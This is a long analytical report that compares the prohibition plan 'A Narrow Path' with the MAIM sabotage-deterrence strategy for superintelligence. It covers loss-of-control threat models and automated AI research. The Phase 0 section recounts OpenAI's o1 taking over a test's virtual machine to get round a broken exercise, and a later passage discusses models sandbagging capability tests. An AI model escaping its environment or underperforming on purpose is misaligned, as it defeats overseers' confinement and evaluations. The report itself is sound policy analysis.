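# A Narrow Path and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: prohibition or deterrence as a strategy for superintelligence

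## The problem both plans address

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, but two plans propose how governments should deal with the prospect. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, would outlaw its development for about 20 years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would make racing for it too dangerous by having each great power threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance.

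The definition requires breadth as well as strength, so a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. A system would qualify if it outperformed the best people in weapons design, biology, software and diplomacy.

### Two dangers

Both plans start from the fear that the builders of a superintelligence would lose control of it. *A Narrow Path* claims that no one knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than its makers, so building it could cause human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control. Companies and armies may hand one decision after another to AI until nobody can take them back, or a single person may release a capable system without safeguards. The most important for this report is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. One system might propose a new training method,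 write the code, run the experiment and choose what to try next.

Hendrycks and colleagues call fully autonomous AI development an "intelligence recursion". Their example is a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. If these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and people would have little time to notice a fault in one generation before it had designed the next. Developers also could not safely test the later stages at full scale, because the test would risk the disaster it was meant to rule out. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that losing control is the default outcome of a recursion run at full speed. This conclusion depends heavily on the weakness of present safeguards, and someone who expects safeguards to improve as fast as capabilities will find it too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues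 respond that developers may get only one attempt.

The other danger arises if humans keep control of superintelligence. A state that had one could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it (Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly"). Nuclear weapons make such a lead hard to get today because of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which any attack would bring devastating retaliation. If one superpower destroyed the other's cities and missile silos, the victim's submarines would still fire back. An AI that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that stopped any surviving missiles, would remove the victim's ability to retaliate. A superintelligence could also provide a more limited advantage, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces alone. On this account,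 it would also speed up every later military invention.

*A Narrow Path* says less about domination. It focuses mainly on extinction and treats rivalry between states chiefly as something that could break a ban. However, it calls for states to coordinate their response, and it warns of the dangers of a response imposed by a single power.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts the chance of losing control of its own crash programme at 20 per cent. It sees the other 80 per cent as victory, but its rival would either share in the catastrophe or live at the winner's mercy. Together, these two dangers give the rival a strong reason to stop the programme and, if it doubts that it can, to start one of its own. If both states run their programmes to the end, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per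 cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders might accept a double-digit percentage risk, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton named before the first atomic test, when scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They illustrate the urge to stop a rival with Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence of what leaders and thinkers will contemplate than of what states will do. Covert sabotage has a stronger record, since the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

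### The two documents

Andrea Miotti (the founder of ControlAI), Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote *A Narrow Path* for policymakers. They accepted that AI could cause human extinction and asked what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. Their three-phase plan moves from national measures to international institutions and then to a science of AI that people can control. As the last phase shows, they want the benefits of transformative AI, and the prohibition is meant to give people time to learn how to get them safely.

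*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, came out in March 2025 and looks at AI from the perspective of national security officials and strategists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When he co-wrote the paper, Wang headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He has since become Meta's AI chief.

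Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence between great powers, together with efforts to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states. They also want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. They call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a standoff in which each state expects rivals to sabotage its AI projects if it tries to dominate through AI. They believe that the AI superpowers are already in this position and that the task is to keep it stable, for instance by making clear in advance how responses could escalate. Under this plan, a state can keep building AI, including AI weapons, and provokes an attack only when a project threatens to give it dominance over the others or to escape control. The standoff would postpone superintelligence, but they do not intend it to last for decades.

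### Shared premises and the point of division

Both plans require states to see what others are building, which means looking for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, such as the tens of thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre. Compute is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second, so ten thousand chips running at full speed for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, would do nearly 10²⁶ FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, and a law can set a limit in FLOP.

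Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium. Unlike algorithms and data, chips are physical objects that officials can count and track. Few companies can make them, most of the world's AI compute sits in large data centres, and satellites can spot undeclared ones. They also argue that compute predicts ability, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks.

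*A Narrow Path* needs the same facts, and Miotti discusses the monitoring of training runs in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe Transformative AI*. But an inspector enforcing a prohibition would use the location of the chips to look for violations, while a saboteur would use it to choose a target.

Both plans oppose letting one country develop superintelligence before the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues argue on practical grounds against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because the site would be visible to satellites and within reach of missiles, and China would not wait passively for the result. *A Narrow Path* objects to any solution that one side forces on the rest.

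The plans differ on whether anyone can get rival powers to accept and obey a binding prohibition. Hendrycks and colleagues think no one can, because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Without a means of verification, each side would also suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They argue that even a signed treaty would fail unless a threat of force backed it.

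This argument is stronger against a voluntary pause than against *A Narrow Path*, which relies on law and on institutions designed to survive rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, and suggest that AI systems might one day carry them out without leaking a rival's secrets. Inspections good enough to stabilize MAIM would remove part of their objection to a treaty. The remaining objection would be that a state able to see its rival complying would still cheat unless it feared attack. *A Narrow Path* depends on the opposite expectation, that governments which take the extinction risk seriously will see that holding back is in their own interest.

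### How far automated AI research has come

Both plans treat AI that improves AI as a danger sign. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as a path to both dominance and loss of control, and Miotti argues against self-improving systems. They distinguished this danger from the AI-assisted research of the time. There is now much better evidence of how far AI development has moved from such research toward AI that improves AI, most of it from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

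METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, along with compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration.

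The doubling is a central estimate, measured against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, Lorica notes, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check it.

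If the doubling is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and the growth rate of that product is the sum of compute's growth rate, *c*, and software's, *s*. To double the sum while *c* stays constant, software must grow at 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. That is 2.5 times if compute had been contributing half as much as software, and 3 times if the two had contributed equally.

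Cotra estimates the speed-up at about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because its size and causes are uncertain. Improving software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the current increase in labour is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the staff's impressions are weak support for it.

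Anthropic published similar evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of its internal work. In August Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The share was 1 per cent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time.

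The 26 per cent figure should be treated with some caution because Claude did the grading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude study how much AI took part in them, and had a separate Claude model rate their level of automation. Even by these ratings, Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. An intelligence recursion, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, had therefore not begun at Anthropic by August.

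Anthropic's safety policy has its own warning threshold, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra judged on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Earlier that week, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing that Cotra quotes. The timing is open to argument, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

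This somewhat weakens the premise about compute. If better software is causing the acceleration, a training run of a given size in FLOP yields a more capable model each year, and inspectors or spies can learn less about what a rival can do by counting its chips. Chips remain worth watching because the research uses them for experiments. But even with 11 weeks, internal data and the company's cooperation, METR produced an estimate that runs from a modest speed-up to a tripling. A foreign intelligence service would usually have to judge a rival's progress from much less evidence.

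## Carrying out the prohibition in A Narrow Path

Chip counts are becoming a poorer guide to what an AI can do, so a law against superintelligence has to forbid more than large training runs. *A Narrow Path* attempts this in its first phase, Phase 0 (Safety), in which each country would immediately pass laws and set up a regulator. Phase 1 (Stability) would add international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing when states compete or cheat. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), researchers would develop the science needed for powerful AI that stays under human control.

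In his Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti explained why the prohibition would last 20 years. With a specific number, planners have to ask whether their measures would hold for that long. He also expects governments to need much of that time to build institutions and scientific foundations, since such projects usually overrun. In 2024 he and his co-authors thought superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years, so the laws would have to be working long before the science was ready.

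### What Phase 0 would forbid

The plan sets four safety conditions. Miotti calls one of them, "No AIs improving other AIs", crucial because a system that can improve itself or design its successor may outgrow every other limit. To exempt ordinary software such as spreadsheet programs, A Narrow Path coins the term "found systems" for AIs, such as ChatGPT, that developers obtain through mathematical optimization instead of writing them by hand. The rule prohibits one found system from improving another, but people may still improve AI, and hand-written code may still optimize other hand-written code. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Developers could still use AI to transcribe their meetings or design chips. Allowing chip design leaves a gap, since better chips also speed up AI.

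The plan also prohibits AIs that can "break out of their environment", where the environment is the computers and accounts the developer has let the system use. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute about a small example from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. Testers gave o1 a hacking exercise with a fault that made it impossible to solve as set. The model gained control of the virtual machine around the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It got past one layer of confinement but never left the server, and people disagree about whether that counts as breaking out. Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases, with the burden of proof on the company.

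A third condition, "no unbounded AIs", bars systems if their developers cannot say in advance what the systems will be unable to do. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before they build it, and Miotti wants similar assurances about dangerous abilities before an AI goes into use. AlphaFold would pass easily because it can only predict the structures of proteins. The developer of a general chatbot would have to show, for instance, that it could not help anyone make a biological weapon, perhaps by proving that its training data contained no chemistry. Miotti believes that general systems can be bounded, but he concedes that no one has done it. Strict enforcement would therefore take today's general-purpose models off the market until their developers could bound them.

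The remaining condition limits how generally capable an AI may become. Regulators would apply it mainly through compute.

Early critics focused on the rule against AIs improving AIs. One commenter on the announcement of *A Narrow Path* argued that the rule would stop few additional threats, and that governments would find it either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the definition of found systems confines the rule to a very small subset of AI activities. Another commenter answered that nearly every useful AI today is a found system. The authors have a point, since most people who use ChatGPT are not using it to improve an AI, but AI developers do use AI this way. Anthropic already uses Claude in most of its AI research and development, so a government that adopted the rule now would be ordering the company to give up its normal way of working. When asked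 about an OpenAI researcher who gets a language model to write code, Miotti said that such cases lie on a spectrum and that courts would have to settle the difficult ones.

### Licences and the shrinking threshold

A developer would need a licence from the national regulator to train a model above a compute threshold. The regulator could halt a training run or an entire project, revoke a licence permanently, remove the team responsible and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. One reader of the announcement feared that providers would hesitate to do so because a shutdown would cost them or the developer money. The reader suggested letting the regulator control the shutdown instead, and letting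 companies sue if it acted needlessly.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that training efficiency triples every year. A result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP now would need 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP, five years later. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent developers from achieving that result today, but not after a little over two years. To keep preventing it, the regulator would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and the rule would apply to more and more universities and small companies.

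The real rate of software progress may be rising. If it has risen as much as Cotra estimates, a threshold would go out of date sooner. At double the speed, the five-year fall in the illustration would take two and a half years. A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it use more computation on each answer, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy for ability. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that under the plan regulators would set AIs the same tasks as remote workers, people who do their jobs entirely through a computer. An AI that outperformed them would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute had gone into it. This is a better test of what the law is meant to restrict, but no government had such a benchmark when he proposed it, and someone would have to choose which workers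 and tasks to use. The test might also catch systems in daily use. A model that can lead research tasks at an AI company may already beat many remote workers, at least at programming. Miotti expects AI to automate most labour during the 20 years without superintelligence, which seems hard to do without triggering this test repeatedly.

The test would also fail if a model deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In June 2025 Apart Research, which organizes short research competitions on AI safety, ran one with ControlAI to find weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, along with a reviewer's comment that identifies sandbagging as a problem. The entry described the definitions as vague and the policies on AI capabilities as technically unsound. It proposed supervising chips from the factory onwards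 and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but said that even these changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The ban on unbounded AIs offers some protection against sandbagging, because a developer would have to prove what its model cannot do, and a poor test score is weak proof. But nobody yet knows how to prove this for a general system.

### Phase 1: inspectors and a joint laboratory

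National laws would not last long if each country suspected the others of racing ahead. The plan would therefore create an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would monitor stocks of compute and check that each member state licenses its developers and enforces the safety conditions. States would also monitor one another.

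Inspectors could start by checking the size and electricity use of data centres. As well as limiting each training run, the plan would cap the total computing power of each data centre. This cap determines the breakout time, which is how long a cheat would need to complete a forbidden run with the chips already on site. For example, a data centre limited to 10¹⁸ operations a second can do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take just over three years. To finish sooner, a cheat would have to smuggle in more chips, which would give inspectors another chance to notice. Improving efficiency also shortens the breakout time. If efficiency tripled in a year, the equivalent run would take about one year instead of three, so the commission would have to keep lowering the cap.

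A cheat could instead spread one training run over a hundred data centres. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that this is inefficient because data moves slowly between distant sites, and that inspections and sanctions would deal with the remaining risk. He puts more hope in chips, still prototypes in 2024, that could check whether a training run has a valid licence and how much compute it is using. A handful of firms, including ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, so a few governments could require these checks.

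The plan's non-proliferation rules would bar anyone from publishing the weights of a sufficiently powerful model, which are the numbers that would let anyone run it. Critics fear that such control over technology would be authoritarian. Miotti answers that states already stop people from building nuclear and biological weapons without becoming totalitarian. He also argues that waiting would make the problem worse, because once dangerous models have spread to millions of computers, governments could contain them only by watching everyone who has one.

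States that joined would also benefit from the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Under strict security, GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies could, and share the results with member states after proving them safe. The interviewer asked what this would be worth to a country like Nigeria, since a system that designs medicines might also design pathogens. Miotti agreed that GUARD might have to release some results only to governments or through other restricted channels. Such a country would therefore give up its own advanced AI for benefits that GUARD could withhold. The reviewer quoted by Longterm Wiki also saw too little incentive to join in Phase 0, when GUARD would not yet exist.

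Miotti leaves borderline cases under national law to the courts, and wants outside inspectors rather than companies to judge whether a system has broken the safety conditions. Members would monitor and sanction any state that refused to join, or joined and cheated. Miotti expects sanctions to work, but he sees few stronger measures short of war. If states will not cooperate, he says, one country will have to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power is "quite tricky". He argues that governments should try cooperation before war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, also proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence for a long time.

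### How the treaty might fail in China

Such a treaty would not work without China, but parts of the plan fit China's political system badly. A Narrow Path proposes national regulators that are independent of political decision-making. A Chinese regulator would have trouble defying Party leaders or a company they favoured, and might begin by overlooking small violations. However, independence may not be essential. The IAEA already inspects civil nuclear sites in China, alongside Chinese agencies that answer to ministries under Party control. This arrangement relies on technical competence and outside checks, and an AI treaty could require the same.

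Local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment, would do much of the daily enforcement. Between 2013 and 2017, when Beijing was trying to reduce air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved only when the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI company that brings jobs and prestige to a province could expect similar protection. It might also train several models below the threshold on chips bought through the grey market, then merge them into a more powerful one. The regulator would see only paperwork showing that each run was legal.

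China's central government could also change its mind. As long as China depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, it would lose a lot by leaving the treaty. If it learned to make enough of its own, it would lose less and be more tempted to leave. For the United States, the problem comes at the start, because the country in the lead has the most to lose by stopping. The plan deals with defection by states in Phase 1, but both governments would weigh that possibility before signing anything.

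Miotti replies that the IAEA works reasonably well, and that the United States, China and Russia all accepted a ban on human cloning despite cloning's economic and strategic value. He also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, while acknowledging that some states have broken it. The convention is a weaker precedent than he suggests, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Nuclear inspections in China are better evidence for the plan, though they cover civil sites and do not require China to give up a military advantage.

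### Phase 2: a science of intelligence

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that AI developers are like engineers working before anyone could measure temperature. They know that more compute makes a model more capable, but they cannot predict which abilities will appear at which size. Phase 2 would begin by measuring AIs and people on the same real tasks, then work towards a general theory of intelligence. With a good enough theory, regulators could work out how much intelligence is too much and keep AI below that level by a safety margin.

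Developers would also write down exactly what an AI may and may not do, then prove mathematically that it complies. Programmers have done this for some military and nuclear software. Miotti does not expect a complete proof for an advanced AI at first. He would start with proofs for its most important parts, under stated assumptions such as no internet access and a fixed amount of compute. He calls the result transformative AI, which could automate most kinds of work but would still be a tool.

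The interviewer objected that engineers usually build things before they understand them, as with the steam engine. Miotti answered that people can learn from a factory explosion because most of them survive it, whereas a failure with superintelligence might not allow a second attempt. If he is right about the stakes, that justifies putting the science first, but it isn't evidence that the science will be ready in 20 years. GUARD would also concentrate the riskiest permitted research in one organization, where a mistake could cause the accident that everyone else had stopped work to avoid. Miotti would require strict security and proof of safety before release, but some accidents could happen before then.

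### The campaign for a ban

ControlAI has been urging lawmakers to support a prohibition, with the most visible effect in Britain. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. Perrigo (2026) reported the same day, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that a bill in the United States also sought a ban. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international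 agreement, starting with a "coalition of the willing".

The government opposes the bill. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Such bills seldom pass without government support. Parliament set the bill's second reading for 13 November.

Ministers gave a fuller reason when they rejected a separate proposal for a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI. They argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or another country developed one like it, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The same argument applies to any Phase 0 law that one country passes alone. *A Narrow Path* is largely consistent with this argument, which is its reason for proposing Phase 1. But some country has to legislate first, and the letter's signatories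 want Britain to do it and bring others along.

Later that month, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. In October the British government was still trying to present itself as a leader on AI regulation, but Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that it could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

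## Carrying out deterrence by threatened sabotage

*A Narrow Path* proposes a ban that governments must agree on before anyone can enforce it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could start without an agreement, because it relies mainly on spying and cyberattacks, which powerful states already use against each other.

### From watching to sabotage

If the United States led in AI, China's intelligence agencies would watch American projects through satellites, informants and hacked networks. The roles could also be reversed. China's leaders would judge whether any project threatened the country's survival, either because it might give the United States dominance or because it might escape control. The risk of dominance depends more on the gap between the two countries than on the power of any one model, so it would give China little reason to attack a strong American system that it could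 match within weeks.

If China's leaders did see a threat, they would warn the US government and, if it continued, disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the means only broadly, from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage that disables AI infrastructure. These form an escalation ladder, a series of responses ordered by severity that the rival knows in advance. Covert sabotage is near the bottom, open cyberattacks and physical strikes are higher, and threats against targets unconnected with AI are at the top. Ideally the threat of sabotage is enough, because a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to race.

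*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is credible because advanced AI is easy to damage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), but under MAIM a state strikes before its rival builds superintelligence rather than after an attack. It strikes early because it may be unable to resist a superintelligence once one exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

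A game-theoretic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps explain why the timing matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Let *V* be the value of success, *D* the damage from the war that follows failure, and *I* the resources needed to mount the strike, with peace worth about zero. The strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and π is 10 per cent, *V* would have to exceed 910. The ability to retaliate keeps the peace by making *D* very large and π very small. In a race for human-level AI, the paper finds no credible second strike, because the winner dominates the loser completely.

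The formula also gives a rough idea of what MAIM must achieve. Here π is the chance that a project reaches superintelligence before a rival stops it, and *D* is whatever its owner loses beyond the investment if the rival stops it. If sabotage destroys only the project, *D* is zero and the threshold falls to *I*/π. At the same odds, racing is worthwhile once the prize is worth more than ten times the investment, and world dominance might easily be worth that. To deter a determined state, sabotage would therefore have to work almost every time or have consequences worse than losing the project.

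### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that great powers will behave this way and that they should make the resulting standoff stable. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* criticized them for blurring the two claims. A reader can accept one without the other, for example by expecting states to sabotage AI projects but thinking it a disaster, or by liking the idea but doubting that any government would dare.

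*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the superpowers are already in this standoff. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by the same authors, makes the weaker forecast that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility.

The weaker version fits the public record better. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why states have not already used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from early 2026, Mazarr, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, judged that neither government was yet thinking in these terms. He found that US officials assumed they would stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese experts said they expected a gradual contest, in which using AI matters as much as having the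 best model. Covert sabotage could have escaped notice, but a secret attack without a warning does little to deter anyone.

### Keeping the standoff stable

The recommended measures are meant to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would explain their escalation ladders beforehand, so that rivals could tell a limited attack from the start of a general one. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and give the victim less reason to hit back hard. They would make their data centres more transparent to keep rivals from attacking harmless projects out of fear. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose regular talks about which AI projects each side would find intolerable.

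MAIM also requires each power to leave its own AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden these projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. According to Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a United States that wanted MAIM to work might not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, because China would need to see what American companies were doing and be able to use a cyberattack instead of missiles.

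Such openness is hard to combine with nonproliferation, the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* meant to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states. Companies would need enough security to stop a criminal gang but not enough to stop Chinese intelligence, and model weights could spread beyond the government that stole them. The remaining part, competitiveness, covers economic and military strength. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, because an invasion of Taiwan could cut off its main supply.

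### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the forecast into steps and gives each a probability. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging.

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. If AI improves too quickly, China may not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. He thinks a transition over months or years would probably give China time to respond. But Chinese leaders may find the idea too speculative, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon.

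If China expects this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it attacks and delays American AI by at least six months. China would have little reason to trust American promises of restraint, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. It might still hold back because it fears retaliation or thinks it could keep up by copying or stealing American models.

He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Most Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance, and China might agree to slow its own AI in return. But hawks in Washington could portray any concession as weakness.

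The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. A commenter on Delaney's review, who was more confident that China would use milder forms of sabotage, arrived at about 60 per cent.

| | Delaney | 80 per cent at each step | Commenter, milder sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| China acts | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 80% | 70% |
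| All three | 25% | 51% | 60% |

As the middle column shows, even someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance should put the chance of the whole sequence only slightly above 50 per cent. The commenter's overall estimate also depends on counting mild attacks. For the most extreme attacks, the commenter put the chance that China acts at only 20 per cent, which would reduce the overall estimate to about 13 per cent.

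Delaney says he treats the steps as largely independent, but he can multiply their probabilities without that assumption if each one takes the earlier steps as given. The harder problem is that each government acts on what it expects the other to do. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and the United States may never race if it expects China to attack. If the United States held back for that reason, the threat would have worked, yet the step "China acts" would fail, because Delaney defines it by the delay that attacks cause. His 25 per cent is therefore a better estimate of the chance that sabotage would slow the United States than of the chance that the threat of sabotage would.

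The numbers are also one analyst's judgements about events with no close precedent. Another commenter doubted that elderly party officials would feel sure enough of their coming disempowerment to risk a war. If that doubt lowered the 70 per cent estimate to 40, the total would be about 14 per cent. A six-month delay also does not mean that the standoff would last for years. Delaney thinks that would depend on verification.

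Even a reliable forecast would not settle what to recommend. Delaney compares futures in which sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead. A reader's preference among them will depend on how bad nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much they mind sharing the future with China.

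### Red lines and visibility

AI improves in small steps, none of which is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call the resulting problem "salami slicing". If the United States adds a little computing power and a little automation every month, no single step gives China a clear reason to attack. MIRI adds that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training. A red line around dangerous abilities would therefore cover a lot of ordinary AI development, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

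Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the paper does name a red line, a fully automated intelligence recursion, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. For example, American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test that threshold. If talks fail to settle what each side will tolerate, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild attacks to make those limits clear.

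The power-grid example is a loose match because automation happens by degrees, while a blackout is a single event. A rival that saw the share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rise from 26 per cent would have to choose whether to act at 50 per cent, at 90 or only at 100. Delaney's example of Russian drones fits better. Russia does not know exactly what a drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. A vague line can discourage a state from going too far, though it may not stop the state from advancing slowly.

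MIRI also worries that a recursion could finish before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. If that proves too short, they say, states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines.

But a state has to see when a rival crosses a line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. METR's work at Anthropic supports Arnold's argument, because METR's estimate was very imprecise even with the company's help. In RAND's commentary on Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, and they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

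Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them by making projects more transparent. They are right that rivals would be suspicious anyway, but MAIM gives a suspicious state a doctrine for attacking, so a mistake about a rival's progress could do more harm than it would without that doctrine.

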